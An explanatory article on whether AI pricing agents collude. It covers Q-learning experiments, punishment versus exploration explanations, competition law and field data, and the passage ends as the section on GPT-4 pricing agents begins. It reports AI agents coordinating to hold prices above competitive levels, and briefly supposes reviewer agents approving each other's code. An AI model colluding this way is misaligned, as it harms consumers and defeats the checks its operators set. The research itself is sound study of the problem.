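# Emergent coordination and collusion among AI agents: whether it happens, how it is detected and what would explain it

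## What do coordination, collusion and emergence mean for a group of AI agents?

An AI agent here is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. *Coordination* means that several agents' actions fit together because each agent's actions depend, directly or through shared signals, on what the others do. For example, a group of agents may settle on a shared convention, a division of labour or a high price. Coordination is *emergent* when nobody designed it or told the agents to produce it. *Collusion* is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of others, or of the goal or rule that their operators gave them. Examples include two firms' pricing programs that keep prices high, and two agents that are told to check each other's code but approve all of it.

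Much of the research is about pricing. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015. The idea became prominent when *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported that simple learning programs raised prices in simulated markets without exchanging messages.

### Two kinds of agent

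Calvano and colleagues used small reinforcement learners, programs that learn to repeat actions that have worked well and drop those that have not. Each agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for every action in every situation. Each entry estimates the profit that the action will bring from then on. In the standard pricing experiment, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so with 15 possible prices the table has 3,375 entries. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, less often as the run goes on. After each round, it moves the entry it just used a little toward the profit it earned plus the value of the new situation. The agent starts with no knowledge of the market and learns slowly, often over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

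A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, that acts repeatedly using a written prompt, a memory and often tools. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent is told its own price, sales and profit each period but not how demand works, and the prompt tells it over what span of time to maximise profit. The model stays the same throughout, and its behaviour changes because the record it is given changes. It may also bring knowledge that no Q-learner has, since its training text includes textbook chapters on competition among a few sellers. Firms have begun to try such agents outside the laboratory. The paper mentions Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop.

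### Four things that look alike

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and one morning both show the same higher price. The wholesale price may have gone up overnight, and each owner may have passed the rise on without checking the other's price. The owners would then be similar agents reacting to the same signal, and each would have set the same price even if the other station had closed.

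Coordination requires that one agent's choice depend on another's. For example, one station stays open all night because its neighbour closes at ten, while the neighbour closes at ten because night customers go to the station across the road. This need not harm anyone. Agents can also coordinate through a shared signal. At a traffic light, a driver goes on green because she expects the cross traffic to stop on red.

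Tacit collusion is collusion that agents sustain by observing and responding to one another's actions, without any stated agreement. For example, the owners of two petrol stations each read the other's price sign and expect the other to match any cut within the hour. Neither cuts its price, so motorists pay more than they would if the two competed. In explicit collusion, the owners agree on the price, for instance by telephone. A motorist can't tell from the posted prices whether they result from the wholesale price, tacit collusion or an explicit agreement.

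Researchers disagree about how much a high price proves. Calvano and colleagues hold that it proves little. They define collusion as requiring a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each seller a reason to keep the price up. Without one, the sellers may simply have failed to learn which prices are most profitable. Wu and Zeevi simulate "oblivious" sellers, which estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals. Three runs with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the cartel price and somewhere between. Because no seller was responding to another, even the high-priced run was not tacit collusion in the sense above. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a high price harms consumers whatever process produced it, and that nobody can inspect that process in a language model anyway. Price does seem the right measure of harm, but it is less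 useful for working out how to bring the price down, because sellers who punish each other's cuts need a different remedy from sellers who have misjudged demand.

### The repeated pricing game

The experiments mostly share one game. In each round the sellers name their prices at the same moment, buyers choose, each seller collects its profit, and the next round begins. Economists call it Bertrand competition when sellers choose prices and let the quantities follow. With identical goods every buyer would go to the cheaper seller, and the sellers would undercut each other all the way down to cost, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. Most products are not identical, so Calvano and colleagues use a logit demand formula, under which a lower price wins more of the buyers but never all of them. The share of buyers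 who choose product $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the price of product $i$ and $a_i$ is its quality. $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers; as it approaches zero, the products become interchangeable. The last term in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Without it, buyers would always have to buy something, and a cartel's best price would have no upper limit, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes for the same model. A seller with cost $c$ per unit earns $(p_i - c)\,q_i$ in the round.

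The standard setup in Calvano and colleagues has two sellers, a cost of 1, a quality of 2 for both products, $\mu = 1/4$ and $a_0 = 0$. Buyers can still choose not to buy when $a_0$ is zero, since $e^0 = 1$. Two prices serve as benchmarks.

The one-round equilibrium price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing only its own price. Setting the derivative of a seller's profit to zero gives a markup over cost of $\mu/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the seller's share of buyers. With two equal sellers, the solution is a price of 1.4729, which *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) also reports for these parameters. Each seller then serves 47.1 percent of buyers, so the markup is 0.25 divided by 0.529, or about 0.473.

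The cartel price, or monopoly price, maximises the two sellers' combined profit. A cartel makes the same profit whichever member makes the sale, so only the loss of buyers who leave the market limits its price. The markup becomes $\mu/(1-2q)$, which gives a price of 1.9250. Any price above 1.4729 is *supracompetitive*, meaning higher than the price that would result if each seller maximised its own profit in a single round.

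The formula also gives the profits, including those in a round where one seller keeps to the cartel price and the other undercuts it by the most profitable amount.

| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Profit in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller, both at the one-round equilibrium | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.2229 |
| Each seller, both at the cartel price | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.3375 |
| The seller that undercuts | 1.662 | 62.2% | 0.4117 |
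| The seller that stays at the cartel price | 1.925 | 21.7% | 0.2007 |

Buyers lose twice under the cartel. They pay more, and 27 percent of them buy nothing, against under 6 percent at the one-round equilibrium.

To compare experiments, Calvano and colleagues place the sellers' average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale between the two yardsticks. They call the result the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N} = \frac{\bar\pi - 0.2229}{0.1146}$$

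On the profit-gain scale, the one-round equilibrium profit $\pi^N$ is 0 and the full-cartel profit $\pi^M$ is 1. Profit rises steeply just above the equilibrium price and levels off near the cartel price, so prices in between score high. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway from the equilibrium price to the cartel price, the profit gain is 0.71. The simulated sellers choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, none of which exactly equals the equilibrium price of 1.4729. If both sellers simply round that price up to the next allowed one, their profit gain is about 0.12, so a gain of 0.1 is not evidence of collusion.

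### Why a threat can hold a price up

In a single round, each seller has an incentive to undercut the cartel price. A seller that expects its rival to charge 1.925 can earn 0.4117 by charging 1.662, instead of the 0.3375 it would earn by matching that price. Repeated rounds change this calculation because the rival can respond in later rounds.

The simplest answer is what game theorists call a grim trigger: charge the cartel price as long as everyone has done so, and after any deviation go back to the one-round equilibrium price for good. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that keeps to the cartel price earns $\pi^M$ in every round, worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. A seller that undercuts earns the higher profit $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ ever after. Keeping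 to the price is the better choice when

$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N} = \frac{0.0742}{0.1888} \approx 0.39$$

which agrees with the threshold of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues state. Their simulated sellers have a discount factor of 0.95, far above it. At that level the cartel price is worth 0.3375 × 20 = 6.75 to each seller. Undercutting brings 0.41 at once and 0.2229 × 19 = 4.24 later, 4.65 in all. A seller with a discount factor of 0.35 would choose differently: 0.519 for staying, 0.532 for undercutting.

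*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works out the same condition for identical goods, where a seller who undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round and no seller makes any profit afterwards. Two sellers then need a discount factor of at least 1/2, and $n$ sellers need at least $1 - 1/n$. Adding a third seller raises the minimum to 0.67, because each seller's share of the cartel profit shrinks while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

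They add a second condition, that once a seller has deviated, it must be in the others' interest to carry out the punishment. Returning to the one-round equilibrium always meets this condition, because each seller there is already doing the best it can against the other. A temporary price war that pushes profits below their equilibrium level is a harsher punishment and can support higher prices, but the sellers then need a long-run reason to go through with it.

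By the same argument, tacit collusion should disappear in two settings. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish anyone, and sellers with a discount factor of zero have no reason to fear punishment. Experimenters can remove a Q-learner's memory or set its discount factor to zero and see whether the high prices go away. They have less control over how patient a language-model agent is, because they can only describe a time horizon in the prompt and check that the model behaves accordingly.

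### Weak emergence

We can use the inequality to work out which prices patient sellers could sustain, but not which price two learners will reach, or whether they will settle on one at all. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory has little to offer on whether a particular industry will reach a collusive outcome. Theory offers even less for Q-learners, because each one's environment contains another learner that keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues know of no general theorem that such a pair must converge, so they ran simulations.

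The philosopher Mark Bedau calls patterns of this kind weakly emergent. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the state of the parts changes from each moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. Some starting patterns are easy to predict, such as a square block of four cells, which never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, throws off debris and small travelling shapes in all directions, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether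 it grows for ever except to run it.

Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, places weak emergence between two other concepts. A merely "resultant" property belongs to the whole and to no single part, but follows directly from facts about the parts. For example, a set of points forms a circle because the points are all the same distance from a centre. With strong emergence, the whole would have causal powers that nothing about its parts could explain, and Bedau finds no role for it in current science.

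In the pricing game, the parts are the sellers, the rule is their learning procedure and the demand formula, and the large-scale pattern is the course of prices. The sellers' random trials fit Bedau's definition because he counts chance events among the outside conditions. It is less clear whether the high prices strictly meet the definition, which requires that no shortcut exist, whether or not anybody has looked for one. Calvano and colleagues claim only that analytical results seem out of reach at present. Shortcuts do exist for simpler learners. Wu and Zeevi prove mathematically that their oblivious sellers reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting enough. For most groups of AI agents, it is safer to claim only that the pattern follows from the parts and that people currently find it by running the system.

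*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports two objections to the concept of weak emergence. Jessica Wilson objects that whether a pattern can be derived without simulation concerns what we can know, not how things are, and the modeller Joshua Epstein complains that Bedau wants to keep a "mystery gap" between parts and whole. Bedau replies to Wilson that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. But he grants that a derivation by simulation includes accidental detail and can hide a simpler explanation that would hold across many systems. This problem matters more for the study of AI agents than either objection. Agent-based modelling, the practice of simulating many individually specified agents, has long faced the question of whether growing a pattern in a simulation explains it. "Emergence" also has a narrower information-theoretic sense, which concerns what several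 agents' actions jointly reveal about an outcome.

### Agreement in competition law

Competition law has asked whether sellers agreed rather than whether their prices were high, so it is hard to apply to a price that nobody wrote into either program. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements in restraint of trade (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*). The law has good reason to focus on agreement, because prices in a market with few sellers can exceed the competitive level even when each firm acts only in its own interest, and a court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices posted across the road. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that "tacit collusion" need not involve collusion in the legal sense, and suggest that lawyers might prefer "tacit coordination". Authorities do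 consider the possibility of tacit coordination when they review mergers.

Recent legislation has moved this line very little. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates the "common pricing algorithm", which the California Legislature defines as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The act forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action (California Energy Commission, 2026). *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the change as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard, and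 notes that New York's law on the subject covers only residential rents. Competitors who all rent the same language model and feed it each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition, but a violation would still require a conspiracy or coercion. Businesses that run their own pricing software are unaffected, according to the legislative analysis cited in Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). Two firms whose separate programs learned to keep prices high, without any contact between the firms, would therefore appear to fall outside the act.

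## Can simple learning programs keep prices high without being told to?

Simple learning programs can keep prices high in simulated markets without being told to, and the result is easy to reproduce. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. The average price settled at about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the one-round equilibrium price to the cartel price. If both sellers charge that price, their profit gain is about 0.87, close to the 0.85 of the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues hold that prices stay high because the sellers learn to punish each other's price cuts, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject this explanation. They disagree about what ends up in the programs' tables.

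### How a Q-learner fills in its table

In the standard experiment the table has 225 rows, one for each pair of previous prices, and 15 columns, one for each price that the seller could charge next. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the seller's estimate of its total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. After earning a profit $\pi$ there and arriving in a new situation $s'$, the seller revises that one entry and leaves the rest of the table alone:

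$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight given to the newest experience. Calvano and colleagues set it to 0.15 in the experiment they analysed most closely, with a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95. The square brackets contain the new estimate, which uses the highest entry in the new row as the value of the new situation.

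Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. One seller's table shows 6.30 for charging 1.78 again and 6.20 for charging 1.62. It would normally stay at 1.78, but this time it tries 1.62 at random while its rival stays put. By the demand formula it earns 0.354 in the round, against the 0.322 it would have earned at 1.78. Suppose also that the best entry in the new row, for the prices 1.62 and 1.78, is 5.90. The revised entry for the undercut is

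$$0.85 \times 6.20 + 0.15 \times (0.354 + 0.95 \times 5.90) = 6.16$$

The undercut brought in extra profit, but its entry still fell because it led to a row with low values. Those values may be low because the rival does respond to a cut with a low price of its own, or because the seller last visited that row long ago, when the rival was pricing differently. The formula updates the entry the same way in either case, and much of the dispute is about which explanation holds for the tables at the end of a run.

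A seller can learn whether its lower entries are right only through random trials. It makes a random trial in round $t$ with probability $e^{-\beta t}$. Calvano and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.000004 in their main experiment, so every price is random at the start, half are random after about 173,000 rounds, and about 2 percent are random after a million. Over a whole run, the seller visits each entry about 20 times through random trials alone.

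A single Q-learner provably finds the best policy if its environment does not change and it keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof does not cover two sellers that learn at the same time.

### Profits in the simulated markets

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In each session, the same two sellers competed until neither had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 rows of its table for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point. It took about 400,000 rounds when the sellers explored little and several million when they explored a lot. Even if a round lasted only a few minutes, this would take years in a real market, although profits began to rise much earlier.

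Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent. Sellers rarely reached the cartel price itself. In the main experiment, both sellers charged the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions, and each charged a different constant price in another 37 percent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually in two steps.

| Market | Average profit gain |
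|---|---|
| Main experiment, two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| Demand varies at random, mildly | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, strongly | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 allowed prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The impatient sellers at the bottom of the table matter most for the explanation, because threats should not work on them. They nearly compete, with a profit gain barely above the 12 percent that rounding alone can produce. Sellers with no memory of past prices also scored only slightly above that level. Contrary to the theory, the profit gain rose again a little as the discount factor fell further towards zero. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor also makes the sellers overwrite old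 experience faster, which impairs learning.

### A forced price cut

After a session has settled, a researcher can read from the tables what each seller would do in any situation. Calvano and colleagues used this to run a deviation test, in which they forced one seller to undercut its rival for a single round and then let both follow their tables again. In a common case, where both had been charging 1.78, the rival charged about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. The seller that had made the cut charged just above that on average. Prices then rose, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven rounds.

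The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. A seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62 earns 0.03 more in that round. But if both sellers then charge 1.54 in the next round, each earns 0.252 instead of 0.322, so the seller that cut its price loses more than twice what it gained in that one round.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that the sellers have learned a scheme of reward and punishment, and they base this on more than the loss itself. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices below the cut price before raising them again. A system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to do this. Across their settings, harsher responses from the rival went with higher profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76. They also calculate that in about half of the sessions, neither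 seller could have done better along the path of play, given the other's table.

They never saw the textbook "grim trigger" strategy, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. Their explanation is that sellers that keep trying random prices would eventually set off the trigger, leaving both stuck at low prices. Only pairs that learned to restart cooperation could stay profitable while they were still exploring.

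### Sellers that take turns

Two pricing programs rarely change their prices at the same moment, so *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein 2020, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2021) has two Q-learners take turns. One sets a price and keeps it while the other responds. Each seller needs to know only its rival's current price, so with 15 possible prices its table would have 15 rows instead of 225.

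When the sellers could choose from only a few prices, they often settled on a common high price and supported it with rewards and punishments. As Klein gave them more prices to choose from, they more often produced Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price and the decline starts again. These cycles are generally not an equilibrium, meaning at least one seller could have earned more with a different strategy, but the average price was still above the competitive level. Petrol prices in several countries follow a similar pattern.

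Calvano and colleagues object to the turn-taking model because a seller that cannot change its price while its rival responds is committed to that price, which may itself make coordination easier. Klein replies, in effect, that his sellers need less memory than theirs, because they can collude without a record of past prices that no longer affect anyone's profit. Whichever timing is more realistic, the shape of the price path depended heavily on how finely the experimenter divided the price range, so a regulator who looked only for flat high prices would miss collusion in which prices cycle.

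### Does the rival punish?

Using the market model of Calvano and colleagues, Epivent and Lambin forced one seller to raise its price to the cartel level for one round. The rival lost nothing by this and had no price cut to punish, but a price war still followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of sellers. In 960 of them, the rival cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both prices returned to their earlier levels.

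This alone does not refute the punishment reading, because in the theory of repeated games a scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed path, including one that benefits a rival. But Epivent and Lambin note that nobody has documented human cartels that behave this way, and the result does suggest looking for a simpler explanation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose an explanation for why prices return to their old level after a disturbance. With learning and exploration switched off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. Since there are only 225 possible pairs, prices must eventually settle at a fixed pair or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of trained programs, all 225 starting points led to the same fixed pair or cycle. Prices in such a market will return after any disturbance, whether it was a cut, a rise or a software fault. To test how much training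 contributed, they filled the programs' tables with random numbers and ran the same test. Prices returned in 70 percent of trials, against 99 percent for the trained programs, and took 14 rounds on average instead of 5. The return to the old price, which looks like forgiveness after punishment in the original graphs, is therefore weak evidence of a strategy.

Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same pattern. In 92 percent of their sessions, every starting point led back to the long-run prices. They took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation after any accident. They also observed that play usually passed through low prices first. This explains why prices dip below a small forced cut, but not whether the dip serves a purpose. The dip rules out a smooth return to the old price, but a table with low prices in its rarely used rows would also produce it.

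The rival's response affects profit, and the two teams partly agree on this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find that a one-round undercut is unprofitable in 92 percent of their pairs. They then held the rival's table fixed and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices a seller could charge from then on. They computed this exactly, using dynamic programming, a method that finds the best action in every situation by taking all later consequences into account. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the seller's own. Both sellers already had the best plan in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

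These figures are hard to reconcile with the original paper, which put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2 percent and concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations measure different things. In their reading, the 0.2 percent is what a seller gives up by not making one better choice before returning to its usual behaviour. Their own figure compares the usual behaviour with a plan that can abandon it permanently.

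They also trained the programs differently, stopping after two million rounds whether or not the tables had settled and regularly restarting play from random prices. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to establish the size of the gap, but it seems unlikely to disappear.

An experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso bears on whether a seller applies a punishment strategy beyond the opponent it trained with. They matched each trained seller with an opponent that keeps its price high until it is undercut, then never returns to the high price. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 percent undercut this opponent within four rounds and permanently lost the high price. The test is severe because the sellers could no longer learn, but a seller that had acquired a general habit of cooperating with cooperative opponents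 should have passed it.

In the other test, they paired sellers from different runs. These sellers had learned by the same procedure and reached similar prices, yet after the swap their average price fell from two-thirds to about one-eighth of the way to the cartel price. When the original team had swapped partners with learning switched on, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the first round of learning had taken. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had earlier swapped partners with learning off and 20 possible prices, and they also found that prices fell to the equilibrium level on average. They prevented the collapse by giving each seller only its own last price as input.

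A table of 225 rows is large enough to hold a proper punishment rule, though training did not produce one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand and entered them in tables of the same size, and both worked. One punishes for as long as the rival's price stays low, and the other punishes forever.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, attack the claim from another side. They accept that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria, but only over spans of time that are irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. Some arithmetic shows how serious this is. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds ahead is worth 0.6 percent of profit today, and the high prices take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. No firm with those preferences would wait for them. Calvano and colleagues answer that firms would train their programs in a simulator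 beforehand. The partner swaps make that answer less convincing, because most of what a seller learns with one partner is useless with the next.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and his co-authors also examined a market with only two possible prices, where one can check every strategy. Some pairs of strategies passed the deviation test, in that prices recovered after a rival's cut and the cut was unprofitable, but they were neither in equilibrium nor a scheme of reward and punishment. A valid test would have to try every possible deviation, and with 15 prices there are too many strategies to list. For a given pair of tables, the dynamic programming calculation avoids the need to list them by searching directly for the best deviation.

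Whether the trained pairs are tacitly colluding depends on how much undercutting their responses must deter. The sellers observe each other, and their responses make the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable. More elaborate kinds would be profitable, but the sellers have never tried them. The evidence fits a convention the sellers have gradually adopted better than a threat that each holds over the other.

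### High prices without any threat

If fear of punishment does not keep the price up, the sellers must be failing to discover that they could earn more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues suspected this had happened in a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices. The learners held back output, which raised the price. They held back even more when they had no memory and placed no value on future profits, although such sellers cannot punish or fear punishment. Researchers have since identified several ways in which learners can fail to discover the gain from undercutting.

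Abada and Lambin let Q-learners compete in a setting modelled on energy markets and traced the seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study of the usual price-setting game in which Q-learners that explored enough showed no collusion. Calvano and colleagues, however, found that within their range of settings, profit gains tended to be largest when exploration was extensive and learning was slow. These findings may be compatible, because exploration in Calvano and colleagues' experiment always fades to nothing, and a slower fade gives the two sellers more time to find a profitable arrangement before their behaviour becomes fixed. A seller that never stops trying other prices keeps disrupting any such arrangement.

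Too little exploration can also push prices down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the amount of training fixed and increased the number of allowed prices from 15 to 200, so the same number of trials had to cover a much larger table. The average price fell from 64 percent to 23 percent of the way to the cartel price. In their account, a pair of programs needs enough experience near the high price to return to it after a disturbance, but so little experience elsewhere that it never discovers a better plan. They compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium in game theory, where each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens, and any wrong beliefs persist because nothing happens that would correct them.

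Simple learning programs can keep prices high because they never learn to undercut. A Q-learner updates only its profit estimate for the price it has just charged, so while it charges 1.78, it learns nothing about what 1.62 would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes instead had sellers update their estimates for all prices after each round, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. These sellers cared only about the current round, so threats could not influence them. Prices fell to the competitive level, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary of the result. Sellers that differed only in using the usual update had kept prices higher.

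Hansen, Misra and Pai also found high prices with another kind of learning program, a bandit algorithm, which keeps one estimate per price regardless of the situation. Their algorithm tries whichever price could still turn out to be the best, given the uncertainty in its estimates. Klein explains that when demand is not too noisy, the two sellers' algorithms tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each therefore observes how well a high price does when its rival's price is also high, and how badly a low price does when its rival's is also low, but not what happens when it alone is cheaper. Klein doubts that the result is robust, because the result of an older model with a similar mechanism no longer held after minor changes to the sellers' profits.

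In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, sellers have no memory of past prices, so they cannot punish each other. Both sellers' estimates depend on the prices that the two charge together, so their errors become correlated. If the sellers tend to charge high prices in the same rounds, each one's estimate for the high price comes mostly from rounds in which the rival was also expensive, which makes the high price look better than it should. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it can hold prices above the competitive level. They expected sellers with memory to collude much more, since memory makes punishment possible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt this, because their sellers had memory and did not use it to punish each other.

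**The starting values are too high.** Calvano and colleagues also tried filling the tables with large starting values and switching random exploration off. Each price then does worse than the table predicted when the seller first tries it, so the seller moves on to another until it has tried them all. The sellers ended up colluding almost perfectly. In a later paper, the same team used the deviation test and the effect of the discount factor to classify high prices that come from optimistic starting values as "spurious" collusion, and those in the main experiment as "genuine". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that by the team's own standard the main experiment is a mixed case, genuine when tested against a one-round price cut but spurious when tested against the best plan.

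**The sellers ignore each other's prices.** Each seller studied by Wu and Zeevi fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, rather than using Q-learning. It treats the line as its demand curve and charges the price that would maximise its revenue, plus a small random change to help it learn. In one of their markets, a seller's sales equal 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, apart from random noise. Costs are zero. The one-round equilibrium price is 2.5/1.6, or 1.56, and the cartel price is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08.

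Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When both rise by 1, each seller loses 1 unit of sales because of its own increase and gains back 0.4 because of its rival's. Its line therefore has a slope of −0.6, although the true effect of its own price is −1. Because it underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its price, it charges 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, which is the cartel price. If each seller varies its price independently of the other, the mistake disappears and both settle at 1.56.

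The outcome therefore depends on how long the sellers keep experimenting. In the Wu and Zeevi runs that ended at such different prices, the random changes shrank over time. Sellers whose changes stay the same size do reach the competitive price, but they lose revenue by constantly experimenting. Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller that includes its rival's price in its estimates earns more than one that does not, whatever the rival does. High prices are possible in this model when both sellers leave out the other's price, but firms that can choose their software freely have no good reason to do this. They should all end up with the better-informed kind, and prices should be competitive.

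None of these mechanisms rules out the original one. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners charge a high price in every situation, without punishment, and other conditions under which their Q-tables contain something like a grim trigger. The first outcome is harder to sustain because in most models of interest the high price is not an equilibrium of a single round. Learners of the same type may therefore use punishment or not, and researchers have to inspect the tables to find out.

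### Petrol stations in Germany

Researchers rarely have access to the tables of pricing programs used outside the laboratory. Klein observed in 2020 that every known cartel case with pricing algorithms also involved illegal conduct by people. In one case, online poster sellers agreed on prices and used software to carry out the agreement. Programs have also produced absurd prices without any agreement or learning. In 2011, one Amazon seller's program priced a biology textbook 25 percent above a competitor every day while the competitor's program matched prices, until the price reached 23 million dollars.

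The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024), examined how profit margins at German petrol stations changed when stations adopted pricing software. Local markets with just two stations are the most informative, because the researchers can separate those where both adopted the software from those where only one did. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that margins in these markets rose after both stations had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

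This comparison rules out some innocent explanations. If the software simply predicted demand better or saved its owner money, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too. The result also doesn't fit well with one theory of how algorithms raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay argue that when one firm can change its prices faster than another, prices rise for both. If so, prices should rise even with a single adopter. That they rose only with two adopters suggests that the programs' effects on each other matter.

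The station data do not show what kind of effect this is. Owners chose whether to buy the software, and they may have bought it in places where competition was already changing. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so we cannot tell from a rise in margins whether the programs learned at all, or whether they took nearby rivals' prices into account. Most importantly, the data contain only the prices that the stations charged. The evidence against punishment in the simulations came from forcing price rises, swapping partners and making calculations on complete tables, and researchers cannot do any of these with a record of past prices.

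Calvano and colleagues point out that an agency could demand a copy of each firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. Four rival explanations could account for the same high price at the pump, but they predict different test results. If the programs hold prices up by punishing cuts, prices should fall when the agency hides each seller's past prices from the other. If the programs have never learned to undercut, prices should fall when they are given data on the profits that other prices would have earned. If the high price is a habit of one particular pair, replacing either program should lower it, at least until the new pair learns a habit of its own. If each seller has mistaken the effect of the other's price rises for customer loyalty, varying their prices randomly and independently should bring prices down.

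## Do language-model agents collude on prices?

Language-model agents often settle on prices well above the competitive level within dozens of rounds, while Q-learners take hundreds of thousands. The price depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the information the agent receives. It is less clear whether the agents keep each other's prices high by threatening to retaliate against price cuts. Some evidence suggests they do, but in one set of markets the sellers mostly ignored their rivals' price cuts and prices stayed high anyway.

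### The first experiment

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, in runs of 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its cost, a price ceiling more than twice the cartel price, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. It also received the "plans and insights" it had written the round before, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The prompt did not give the demand formula or mention that the rival was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

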